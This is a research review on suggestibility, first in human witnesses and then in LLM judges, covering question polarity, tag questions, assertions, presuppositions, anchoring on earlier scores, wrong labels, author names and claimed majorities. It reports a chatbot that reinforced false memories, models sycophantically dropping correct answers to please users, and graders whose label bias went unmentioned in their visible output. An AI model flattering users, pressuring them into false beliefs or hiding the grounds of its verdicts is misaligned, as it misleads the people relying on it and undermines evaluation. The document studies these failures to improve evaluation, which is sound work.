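Some people are easier to lead than others, and the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson devised a scale to measure the difference. It distinguishes accepting a leading question from backing down under criticism. In the second version of the scale, as described by Biondi, Mazza and colleagues (2020) in *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, an interviewer reads out a short story, and the listener recalls it immediately and again after 50 minutes. The interviewer then asks 20 questions, 15 of them misleading. If the story had no dog in it, for example, a misleading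 question might ask whether the dog was black or brown. The Yield score is the number of misleading questions the listener gives in to.

The interviewer then tells the listener that the answers were poor and asks all 20 questions again. The Shift score is the number of answers that change. Someone who gives in to six misleading questions and later changes four answers scores 6 for Yield, 4 for Shift and 10 out of a possible 35 for total suggestibility. Shift counts changes in either direction, so a person who corrects a mistake gets the same point as one who abandons a right answer.

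The interviewer's manner seems to affect the two scores differently. In *Interrogative Suggestibility*, Bain and Baxter (2000) had either a friendly or an abrupt interviewer test 56 people. Those tested by the abrupt interviewer had higher Shift scores, but their Yield scores, which count first answers to leading questions, appeared relatively unaffected. Bain and Baxter suggest that Yield depends more on stable cognitive abilities and Shift more on social pressure. The division is not clean, however, as Biondi and colleagues found that age was the most important predictor of both scores among 172 Italians aged 55 and over.

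Loftus and colleagues report that young children are also more susceptible to misinformation than adults. Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne asked children about an event the children had taken part in, and later challenged their answers as a defence lawyer might in cross-examination. Many children changed their answers, including correct ones. This resembles Shift more than Yield, because the questioner disputes something the child has already said. The finding also supports the English courts' caution about children who retract an accusation under such questioning.

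### An AI interviewer

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to ask witnesses misleading questions. They showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. One group took a memory test without being questioned first. Another answered 25 yes-or-no questions in a written survey, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera at the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group answered the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script.

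The last group talked to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. If a participant agreed that there was a camera by the car, the chatbot confirmed it and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle. When another participant doubted that one of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this answer did not match its records. That participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

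The table shows how often participants reported the five false details in the memory test.

| Questioning before the test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ reliably, so putting the questions in a chat window had no clear effect by itself. The increase came when the chatbot also commented on the answers, praising witnesses for accepting a false assumption or pressuring them for doubting it. The result is therefore hard to attribute to leading questions alone. In Gudjonsson's terms, the chatbot invited people to yield and then criticised those who had not. The experiment also had no human interviewer for comparison, so it does not show that an AI misleads witnesses more than a person using the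 same tactics would.

A week later, the gap between the groups had narrowed, mainly because the group without misleading questions reported nearly twice as many false details as before. Chan and colleagues suggest that people had begun to confuse what they had seen with what they had imagined or heard. The first memory test may have contributed by asking everyone directly about things like the tattoo, much as the direct questions in Loftus's experiment mentioned the school bus.

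### What carries over to AI judges

An LLM judge normally still has access to the text, so a misleading question cannot change the evidence as it might change a witness's memory of a crash. Starting a new conversation also removes the earlier question, whereas Loftus's students were still affected by a question they had been asked a week before. The memory findings are therefore a poor basis for predicting how AI judges behave.

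The viewers in the hammer example who never noticed the tool are a better parallel, because a judge may also take its answer from the wording of the question when an item is too hard for it to decide. The results with short descriptions in the experiments by Holmes and colleagues and with a cluttered office in those by Murphy and Greene suggest the same, though neither result is firm. A researcher could test this by first measuring how reliably a judge answers each item under neutral wording, then slanting the wording. The problem with "smashed" and "hit" is a reason to use many items and several wordings, since an effect found with one pair of words on one text may not replicate.

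Deference carries over to AI judges too, and Gudjonsson's procedure is easy to adapt. For Yield, the researcher would count how often the judge accepts a suggestion known to be false. For Shift, the researcher would tell the judge that its verdict was poor and ask again. Because a model's answers can vary by chance, the researcher should also ask some items twice without criticism to see how many verdicts change anyway. The researcher should count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, since a good judge ought to correct its mistakes.

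Confusion about sources may have a partial counterpart in debate. In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, the judge has not read the story and could mistake a debater's assertion for something from the story.

Some judges and overseers in these protocols are people, and the memory research applies more directly to them. A consultant that agrees with an overseer's mistaken suggestion and adds convincing detail does much what the chatbot did to the witnesses in the study by Chan and colleagues. An overseer who decides from memory after a long session may no longer know which points came from a quoted passage and which from the consultant. Keeping the transcript open while deciding would be an easy precaution, though none of these experiments tested it.

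## How the wording of the question moves an LLM judge

Research on question wording has focused on polarity (whether the question asks about a quality or its opposite), tags such as "right?", and built-in assumptions. Most of the direct evidence on LLM judges concerns polarity. In nearly all the other experiments, models answered questions about facts or personal choices as ordinary assistants, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a judge might react to a leading question.

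### Positive and negative questions

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this effect on LLM judges. The study asked 14 judges about each item twice, once with a positive question (is this text toxic?) and once with its opposite (is it non-toxic?). The items were 1,000 answers to check for truthfulness, 300 responses to jailbreak attempts, 1,000 possibly toxic texts and 1,000 possibly ungrammatical sentences. The judges reasoned step by step, wrote a one-sentence rationale and answered yes or no. Neither question is leading, but a consistent judge should answer yes to one and no to the other.

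Suppose a judge checks 1,000 answers for truthfulness in this way. It says yes to both questions about 50 answers, no to both about 20, and yes to only one question about the other 930. If YY is the share of items with two yeses and NN is the share with two noes, then

inconsistency rate = YY + NN

acquiescence score = overall yes rate − 50% = (YY − NN) / 2

The inconsistency rate here is 5% + 2% = 7%. The judge said yes 930 + (2 × 50) = 1,030 times in 2,000 answers, so its yes rate is 51.5% and its acquiescence score is +1.5 percentage points. Hwang and colleagues' formula subtracts 50% from the yes rate, not the average across judges, although they call the calculation mean-centring. A negative score therefore means that a judge said yes less than half the time, not that it was less agreeable than the other judges.

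The acquiescence score also indicates how much the wording would change a published result. Suppose the judge consistently rates 500 of the 1,000 answers truthful. A benchmark that uses the question "Is this answer truthful?" would pass those 500 and the 50 with two yeses, or 55 per cent. A benchmark that uses "Is this answer untruthful?" and passes the noes would pass the same 500 and the 20 with two noes, or 52 per cent. The difference between the two pass rates is always twice the acquiescence score. If the judge had instead given two yeses to 35 answers and two noes to another 35, it would have been inconsistent just as often, but the two pass rates would have been equal.

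The table gives the results for all 14 judges. The task columns and the average show inconsistency rates in per cent, and the last column shows the acquiescence score in percentage points.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 | +0.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 23.7 | +2.2 |
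| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 | +1.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.0 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 47.7 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 | 32.7 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 16.7 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 10.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 8.2 | +1.3 |
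| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 | +2.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.6 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 | −1.4 |

Every judge gave contradictory answers on some items. The rate was about 6 per cent for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and more than half for two of the smallest models, which is worse than answering by coin toss. Larger models generally did better, but Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 71 per cent of the toxicity items and only 4 per cent of the grammar items, so a developer who had tested it only on grammar would have thought it reliable.

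Hwang and colleagues also see a pattern by developer, with the LLaMA models leaning slightly towards yes and OpenAI's models slightly towards no. Reversing the question would change the share of items that GPT-5 credits with a quality by about 2.8 percentage points on average. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the change would be 36 points, because that model said no to both the original and the reversed question for nearly half the items.

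Developers cannot reliably detect the problem by reading the judge's rationales. In one case, GPT-5 judged a response to someone who wanted to steal from a charity. When asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered no, because the description was vague. When asked whether the response avoided giving concrete guidance, it again answered no, because the response described a specific tactic. Either rationale would look reasonable to a developer who saw only one of them.

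Judges were most inconsistent on the jailbreak and truthfulness tasks, averaging about 25 per cent, against 17 or 18 per cent for toxicity and grammar. The subject matter may explain the difference, but so may the way the researchers formed the opposite questions. For toxicity and grammar, they used the adjectives "non-toxic" and "incorrect". For truthfulness, they inserted "not", and for jailbreaks, they asked whether the response "avoided" guidance, which is not quite the same as failing to provide it.

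Polarity can also change benchmark scores when the question goes to the model being tested. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. On average, the models' answers were about twice as biased when the question was negative. But with open-ended requests about stereotypes, all eight models gave harmful responses more often to the positive versions, so neither polarity is the safe choice for every test.

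### Do models lean towards "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models classify legal texts, a task close to judging, for example by deciding whether a contract clause was valid. In English, changing the prompt from a choice between two labels to a yes-or-no question made all five models choose the second label, which became "no", 31 to 203 per cent more often. Braun concluded that models lean towards the word "no", unlike people, who tend to agree. Four of the five models seemed to favour "no" even when asked "Do you disagree...?", where "no" means agreement.

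The published counts can also be read differently. For the "disagree" question, Braun compared the number of noes with how often the model had originally chosen the second label, although a no to that question corresponds to the first label. Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions directly, as Hwang and colleagues did, avoids this mismatch. Across those two questions, GPT-4o answered yes 49 per cent of the time and the other four models 60 to 65 per cent. By that measure most of the models lean towards yes, though some of the yeses may come from misinterpreting the word "disagree". The original choice also always listed the same label first, so a preference for the first option could explain part of the drop. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

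The wording clearly affected the answers, but the study does not establish that models favour "no". A task author who assumed they do and tried to correct for it could make the verdicts worse.

### What consistency does not measure

A judge that called every true answer false and every false answer true would have an inconsistency rate and an acquiescence score of zero, even though every verdict was wrong. More realistically, a judge might share a popular misconception and so give the same wrong verdict however the task author words the question. Contradictions reveal a minimum amount of error, because one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong. With an inconsistency rate of 7 per cent, at least 3.5 per cent of all answers are wrong, but the true figure could be far higher.

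To find the true figure, researchers have to compare the judge's verdicts with correct answers or careful human judgments, but few do. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research which found that fewer than 8 per cent of studies using an LLM judge had explicitly checked it against human judgments.

Some contradictions also arise by chance. Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on each item with the same wording, and its verdicts disagreed on 0.8 per cent of items, so chance explains little of that model's 5.7 per cent inconsistency. They did not repeat this check on the other 13 judges, although they set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero wherever the model allowed it.

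*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies twelve bias tests to LLM judges and subtracts the verdict changes that chance would produce. The tests cover bias in general, not polarity in particular. The median of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer judges are therefore not obviously steadier than GPT-4o, and it would be risky to assume that the polarity problem disappeared after GPT-5. The number of biases found depends on the threshold. The median 2026 judge was biased in six of the twelve tests with a margin of 0.02 and in three with a margin of 0.10.

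Trouble with negation can look like a tendency to agree. When a judge overlooks the "not" in "Is this answer not truthful?", it says yes to both the plain and the negated question about a true answer, and no to both about a false one. If half the answers are true, the extra yeses and noes cancel out, so the acquiescence score stays near zero while the inconsistency rate rises. LLaMA 3.2 1B roughly fits that description, with an acquiescence score of +0.2 and contradictions on two-thirds of the items. A researcher would need to know which answers are true to tell the two problems apart, because a judge that tends to say yes gives two yeses to true and false answers alike.

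A negative question can be leading. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that "Is it not probable that...?" can sound like a request for a yes, so the benchmark compares several kinds of negation, including replacing "correct" with "incorrect" and inserting "not".

Asking a question and its negation has an advantage over paraphrasing as a test of framing. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, explains that a model may have good reason to read two paraphrases differently, whereas researchers know in advance how the answers to a question and its negation should relate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) shows the difficulty with paraphrases. It gave two judges a pair of prompts meant to be equivalent and took the majority of 20 verdicts for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under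 both prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. But one prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so the wording was not the only difference, and ten questions are too few for a reliable rate.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

Recent models often answer against a tag question, whereas a friendly witness is likely to go along with it. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested tags on 45 models in July 2026 and extended the study to 106 models by October. The models, answering as ordinary assistants, received 20 personal decisions, such as whether to drink coffee or tea, and had to reply with only yes or no.

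Parikh asked about each option in turn, so a model's own preference for coffee could not affect the average. He or she asked each question in a neutral form ("Is coffee the better choice?"), with a confident tag ("Coffee is the better choice, right?") and with a tentative tag ("Coffee is the better choice, maybe?"). The table shows the panel's average rate of yes answers for three ways of presenting the decision.

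| How the user presents the decision | Neutral question | "Right?" | "Maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if one option is better, without naming the other | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Asks if one option is better, after naming both | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Asks whether to go with an option | 71% | 54% | 75% |

"Maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model and in all three versions. This may be because "maybe" makes a weaker claim, rather than because models defer to hesitant users. Someone can consistently accept that coffee may be the better choice and that tea may be the better choice, but not that each is better than the other. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the user asked whether to go with an option, where this ambiguity matters less.

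Whether adding "right?" raises or lowers agreement depends partly on the model's age. When the question named only one option, the tag raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 in Claude 3 Haiku, though both effects are small and uncertain. It lowered agreement by 28 points in the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tag's effect shifted toward lowering agreement in five of the six model families that Parikh followed over time. The exception was DeepSeek, where the tag raised agreement by 21 points in the v3.2 model.

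Part of the older models' agreement came from a tendency to say yes. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the tag's effect on Qwen 2.5 72B fell from +16 points to zero. The newer models' resistance remained, and 48 of the 49 models that had clearly resisted the tag still did. A forced yes-or-no answer is also ambiguous because a model may say no simply to avoid choosing someone's drink for them.

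The newer models still respond to other kinds of suggestion. When the user wrote "I've settled on coffee. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points compared with the neutral question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Artificial Analysis moved its grading checks to, agreed 28 points less when the question had the tag but 48 points more when the user had already settled on an answer. Both wordings reveal what the user wants to hear, so Parikh concludes that these models respond to the form of the question, and suggests a training step as one possible cause.

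The measured effect of adding "right?" also depends on the question it is compared with. The average effect was −7 points when the user named one option, −1 when the user named both and −17 when the user asked whether to go with an option. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows why, since it almost never said yes to the neutral question when the user had named both options, so the tag could hardly reduce its agreement further. Researchers who report a tag's effect on a judge should therefore also report how the judge answers without the tag.

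These results make it hard for task authors to predict the effect of a tag such as "right?". Asking "This answer is truthful, right?" might produce more passes from an older judge model and fewer from a newer one. But the decisions in Parikh's study had no correct answers, and the tag may have less influence on a judge that has a text to check.

### Stronger assertions

The settled user in Parikh's experiment raised agreement by plainly stating a commitment. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) studied such statements in more detail at the UK AI Security Institute. They measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users instead of giving them an honest assessment. They turned each of 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, into statements, beliefs ("I believe...") and convictions ("I am convinced...").

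Three models responded to these prompts as ordinary assistants, and two LLM judges scored the responses for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Sycophancy scores for the other forms averaged 24 percentage points higher, rising from statements to beliefs to convictions. Rewriting an assertion as a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

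Some of the gap between questions and assertions comes from the scoring, because a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The rise from statements to convictions is better evidence that confidence matters, since the user takes a position in all of them. The findings are also compatible with Parikh's, because a user's declared certainty can increase agreement even if newer models have become less sensitive to the tag "right?"

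Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, come closer to testing judges. One of their three tasks asks a model which of two responses, A or B, better answers a question. Just before the model replies, the prompt adds a suggestion in one direction or the other, such as "It's certainly A" or "It's certainly not A." The suggestion contains no argument or evidence. The sycophancy score is

S = log₁₀[(P(A | nudged towards A) + 0.000001) / (P(A | nudged away from A) + 0.000001)]

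where P is the share of 500 items on which the model picks A. If a model picks A 80 per cent of the time after the first suggestion and 40 per cent after the second, S is about 0.3. A score of zero means that the direction of the suggestion made no difference to how often the model picked A.

All six models had positive average scores on this task. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest, 0.25, meaning it picked A about 1.8 times as often when nudged towards it. Mistral Large 3 averaged 1.35 and reached 5.97 when the prompt included "Consider that it's certainly A." A score that high is possible only if the model never picked A after the opposite instruction, because even one such choice among 500 items would have kept S below 2.7. This extreme value also raises the model's average.

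The form of the suggestion also mattered. For Llama 4 Scout, instructions to consider an answer scored 0.28 when worded tentatively and 1.83 when worded with certainty. Tagged statements such as "Certainly it's A, isn't it?" scored only 0.10, and questions such as "Isn't it certainly A?" had almost no effect. A trial judge would probably call both the tagged statements and the questions leading, yet plain instructions moved this model much more. The questions may have scored low partly because their counterpart, "Isn't it certainly not A?", is hard to understand.

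Bhalla and Gligorić found stronger effects on this task than on moral judgments about social conflicts, which suggests that models may be especially easy to sway when they compare two responses. But they did not know which response was better, and they limited the models' answers to one token (a word or part of a word). A judge that reasons before answering, as those in the polarity experiment did, might be harder to sway.

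In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put more than 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models, again acting as ordinary assistants, and added the user's opinion in 21 forms. Because the questions had known answers, the study could separate helpful suggestions from harmful ones. Correct opinions raised every model's accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it. The user's confidence and the source of the opinion made a considerable difference. Claims of expertise and pressure not to disappoint the user made little difference, with accuracy varying by at most two percentage points between forms.

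The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was a wrong answer, average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, to 28 per cent. The next most harmful wording attributed the wrong answer to an expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that "What do we think?" can be a request to repeat what the user has just said, so the larger drop may not reflect any change in the model's judgement.

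Models were most likely to abandon a correct answer on the hardest questions. This fits the parallel with witnesses who never noticed a detail, although here the model had answered correctly without the suggestion. Larger models gave up correct answers less often, but they were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user endorsed a wrong answer.

### Assumptions inside the question

Questions can also assume a claim, as in "What is the most serious error in this answer?" *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) sorted questions about factual claims into five levels by how strongly they assumed the claim was true. When the claims were false, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, set to low reasoning, was accurate 78 per cent of the time at the weakest level and 26 per cent at the strongest.

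Reasoning helped some models more than others. Qwen 3 8B's accuracy fell from 75 to 37 per cent without reasoning, but only from 80 to 55 per cent with it. More reasoning did little for GPT-OSS 20B, whose accuracy still dropped to 30 per cent at the medium setting. These models were answering users' questions, and their drops in accuracy resemble what Loftus found with witnesses.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, finance and medicine, and compared suggestions in the question itself with suggestions in a premise attached to it. In one legal example, a customer asks whom to name in a small-claims case against a chain store, and the model must decide whether the query is about courts or consumer rights. The question put to the model can name the wrong category, a premise can draw attention to the customer's dissatisfaction with the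 store, or the prompt can do both.

In the multiple-choice version, models got 55 to 62 per cent right when the question was neutral, 70 to 90 per cent when the framing favoured the correct answer, and 48 to 62 per cent when it favoured a wrong one. Questions that named a wrong answer especially hurt weaker models. Mistral 7B fell to 28 per cent, while Llama 3.1 70B still got 61 per cent. Some of these questions, such as "Is this a consumer question?", are not leading, while others end in "right?" or "correct?"

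Misleading premises appeared to do much less damage. Every model was more accurate with a misleading premise and a neutral question than with the neutral question alone, and Mistral 7B reached 85 per cent. Even a harmless premise would not raise accuracy, so the items with misleading premises were probably easier for some other reason. The comparison is only weak evidence that judges can ignore a misleading premise.

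Kim and colleagues also report a "strict" score, which credits a model only if it answers every version of an item correctly. On yes-or-no questions, all nine models scored 0.0 per cent, although they answered 52 to 61 per cent of the individual questions correctly. Each item has at least 54 versions, so even a model that was right 98 per cent of the time, with errors scattered at random, would pass only about a third of the items.

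Some of the expected answers are debatable too. In the small-claims example, the benchmark counts "no" as correct when the question is whether this is a courts question "based on" the customer's dissatisfaction. The answer could reasonably be "yes", because it is a courts question, even if the reason given is poor. The zero shows that these models are sensitive to wording, but it exaggerates how unreliable they are.

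One false assurance had a large effect in a task closer to judging. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) had two models look for "code smells", signs of poor design in software. When the prompt said that the code had already passed an automated check, both models reported almost no defects. Llama 3.1 found half of the overly long functions with ordinary wording, but almost none with biased prompts. A real check result would be relevant evidence, so the models' mistake was to give the statement more weight than the code. The next section covers similar information, such as earlier scores.

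Teaching a judge to reject false assumptions can also make it reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested methods in which a model lists a question's assumptions and checks each one before answering. The methods that were better at catching false assumptions tended to do worse on ordinary questions, because their weak fact-checking also rejected true assumptions. A judge with the same weakness might respond to "What is the most serious error in this answer?" by denying a real error. Asking "Does this answer contain an error and, if so, what is the most serious one?" avoids the assumption without requiring the judge to detect it.

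## How surrounding information moves an LLM judge

The information around a question can influence an LLM judge even when the question itself is neutral. For example, "Does this answer contain an error?" may appear just below the line "Previous reviewer's score: 2 out of 5", so the judge sees someone else's conclusion before it has assessed the answer. A proposed label, the name of the answer's author, a claim about what most people think, or a user's objection to the judge's first verdict can have a similar effect. Some of this information is useful, so using it is not always a mistake.

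### Earlier scores

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65.

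Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether earlier scores affect LLM judges in the same way. They used 20 texts that GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but not exceptional, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

The judges scored the same texts under three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. Each judge scored every text 100 times per version at each of four temperature settings, for a total of 192,000 runs, of which 185,271 produced a usable score.

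The table shows how the third version changed the results compared with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

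The drop in score was statistically clear for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, although it was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. The changes in pass rate for the two Llama models could be due to chance. A small drop in score can still matter when many scores are close to the pass mark, as they were for Gemma. Its average score fell by only 0.07, but its pass rate fell by almost six percentage points. Averaged across judges, scores fell by about 0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews.

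Scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise, so any disturbance would tend to lower them, but this can't explain the whole effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked separately at 60 combinations of judge and text that averaged between 3 and 4.5 in the first version. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change was −0.23.

It is less clear that the judges were anchoring on the number. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, because the experiment imitates a system in which only failed texts come back for another attempt. A judge that saw an earlier score could therefore also infer that a previous attempt had failed. The third version of the prompt also added an attempt number, so the researchers cannot attribute the whole drop to the score.

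Closer tests of GPT-4.1 gave mixed results. It gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision and 4.36 when the prompt also included an attempt number and an earlier score. The probability that its score began with a 4 rose from 7 per cent to almost 100, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the model seems to have reacted to the failed attempt rather than to the size of the earlier score. On one of the summaries, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score, which is closer to ordinary anchoring. The study did not test earlier scores above 4, so it cannot show whether a high score would make a judge more generous.

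### Wrong labels on real cases

The same researchers used 441 messages from a commercial system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with its rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model, Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 errors when the prompt left out the older model's label. When the prompt described the case as a further attempt and included the wrong label, it corrected only 25, a fall of 48 per cent. For the other 219 messages, the researchers made up a wrong label. GPT-4.1 got 167 of these messages right without the label and 150 with it. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 (10 per cent).

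These results show that a wrong label does harm, but a working system would also show the judge many correct labels, and the experiment included none. Without labels, GPT-4.1 judged 215 of the 441 messages correctly, slightly fewer than the older model's 219. If it had seen all of the older model's labels, it would have corrected 23 fewer of that model's 222 errors. To make up for that loss, it would have had to get 190 of the other 219 messages right instead of 167. Correct labels might well have helped that much, so removing the labels would not necessarily make this system more accurate.

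A weak correlation between LLM and human scores can also be mistaken for a sign of anchoring. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), LLM judges scored how likely two records were to describe the same thing, and some prompts revealed the correct label. With those prompts, the judges' scores correlated strongly with human scores for records that did not match (0.78 to 0.87) but weakly for records that did (0.23 to 0.41). The label may have anchored the judges, but people had given all the matching pairs high scores, and such a narrow range would lower the correlation even without anchoring.

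### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

A developer who cannot remove an earlier score might ask the judge to reason more carefully or to ignore the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried both with GPT-4.1, first on a single summary.

| Instruction | Score without earlier score | Score with earlier score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
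| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the drop, and step-by-step analysis made it larger. With the warning, it no longer mattered whether the earlier score was high or low, but including one still lowered the result. The warning also raised the score when there was no earlier score to disregard, so a developer who compared only the two results with an earlier score, 3.82 and 4.04, might wrongly conclude that the warning had halved the drop.

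The warning worked better on the messages with made-up wrong labels. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74 per cent both with and without the label, and 7 of 163 correct judgments switched to the wrong label, compared with 17 of 167 under the ordinary prompt and 20 of 149 with step-by-step reasoning.

For the messages that the older model had mislabelled, both instructions doubled the number of errors GPT-4.1 corrected when it saw the label, from 25 to 50. The label still reduced corrections, since without it GPT-4.1 corrected 66 errors with the warning and 82 with step-by-step reasoning. A warning may therefore be worth trying, but a developer would have to test it on the actual judge and task. These results come from one model, one summary and one company's data.

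### Who wrote it

Naming an author can also change how a judge rates a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, once without a source and nine times with it attributed to different sources, such as another model or "a person from China".

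Without a source, the models agreed with most statements almost completely. Naming a Chinese author lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6 points overall and 24 on international relations. In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when the statement came from "a person" and 0 per cent when it came from "a person from China". It reasoned that someone from China should be expected to support the One-China principle. That might be a reason to doubt who wrote the statement, but it has no bearing on how good the argument is.

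These ratings measured agreement with opinions, so they had no correct value, and the largest effects came from a few disputed topics. Nationality may have much less effect on how a judge grades mathematics.

Labels naming an AI model can also affect grading without appearing in the judge's explanation. In *Value Leakage* (2026), AI graders chose between answers tagged with model names and showed substantial bias towards some labels. Another model read the graders' visible output from 1,500 runs and found no mention of such a bias.

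*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that recent judges were much less sensitive to model names. The researchers put a strong model's name on the worse of two answers and a weak model's name on the better one. In the five judges from 2026, these labels changed only 1 to 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. However, the prompt included an instruction not to favour certain names, which may explain part of the difference.

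### Majorities and citations

Older LLM judges often followed a claimed majority. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025), Ye, Wang and colleagues asked six models to choose between two answers, then added a sentence such as "90% believe that R1 is better" (R1 being one of the answers). Claude 3.5 changed its choice in 39 per cent of comparisons, compared with 8.5 per cent when the researchers repeated the original prompt. GPT-4o was the steadiest of the six, changing 21 per cent of its choices with the added sentence and 7.5 per cent without it. The size of the claimed majority made little difference.

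*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reran this test in October 2026 and found that a claimed majority changed only 1 to 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance in the newer judges. Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed one such claim, writing that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy." Newer training probably doesn't fully explain the smaller effect, because GPT-4o was tested in both studies and its changes beyond chance also fell, from about 13 verdicts in 100 to 3. The second study used more comparisons, a lower temperature for GPT-4o and a different order of answers, any of which could have reduced the effect.

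Some new judges are still swayed by a claimed majority. Perplexity Decider and Clef, both built on the language model Qwen3.8-27B, are cheap judges that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. After accounting for chance, a claimed majority changed 26% of Perplexity Decider's verdicts and 27% of Clef's, but only 6% of Qwen's.

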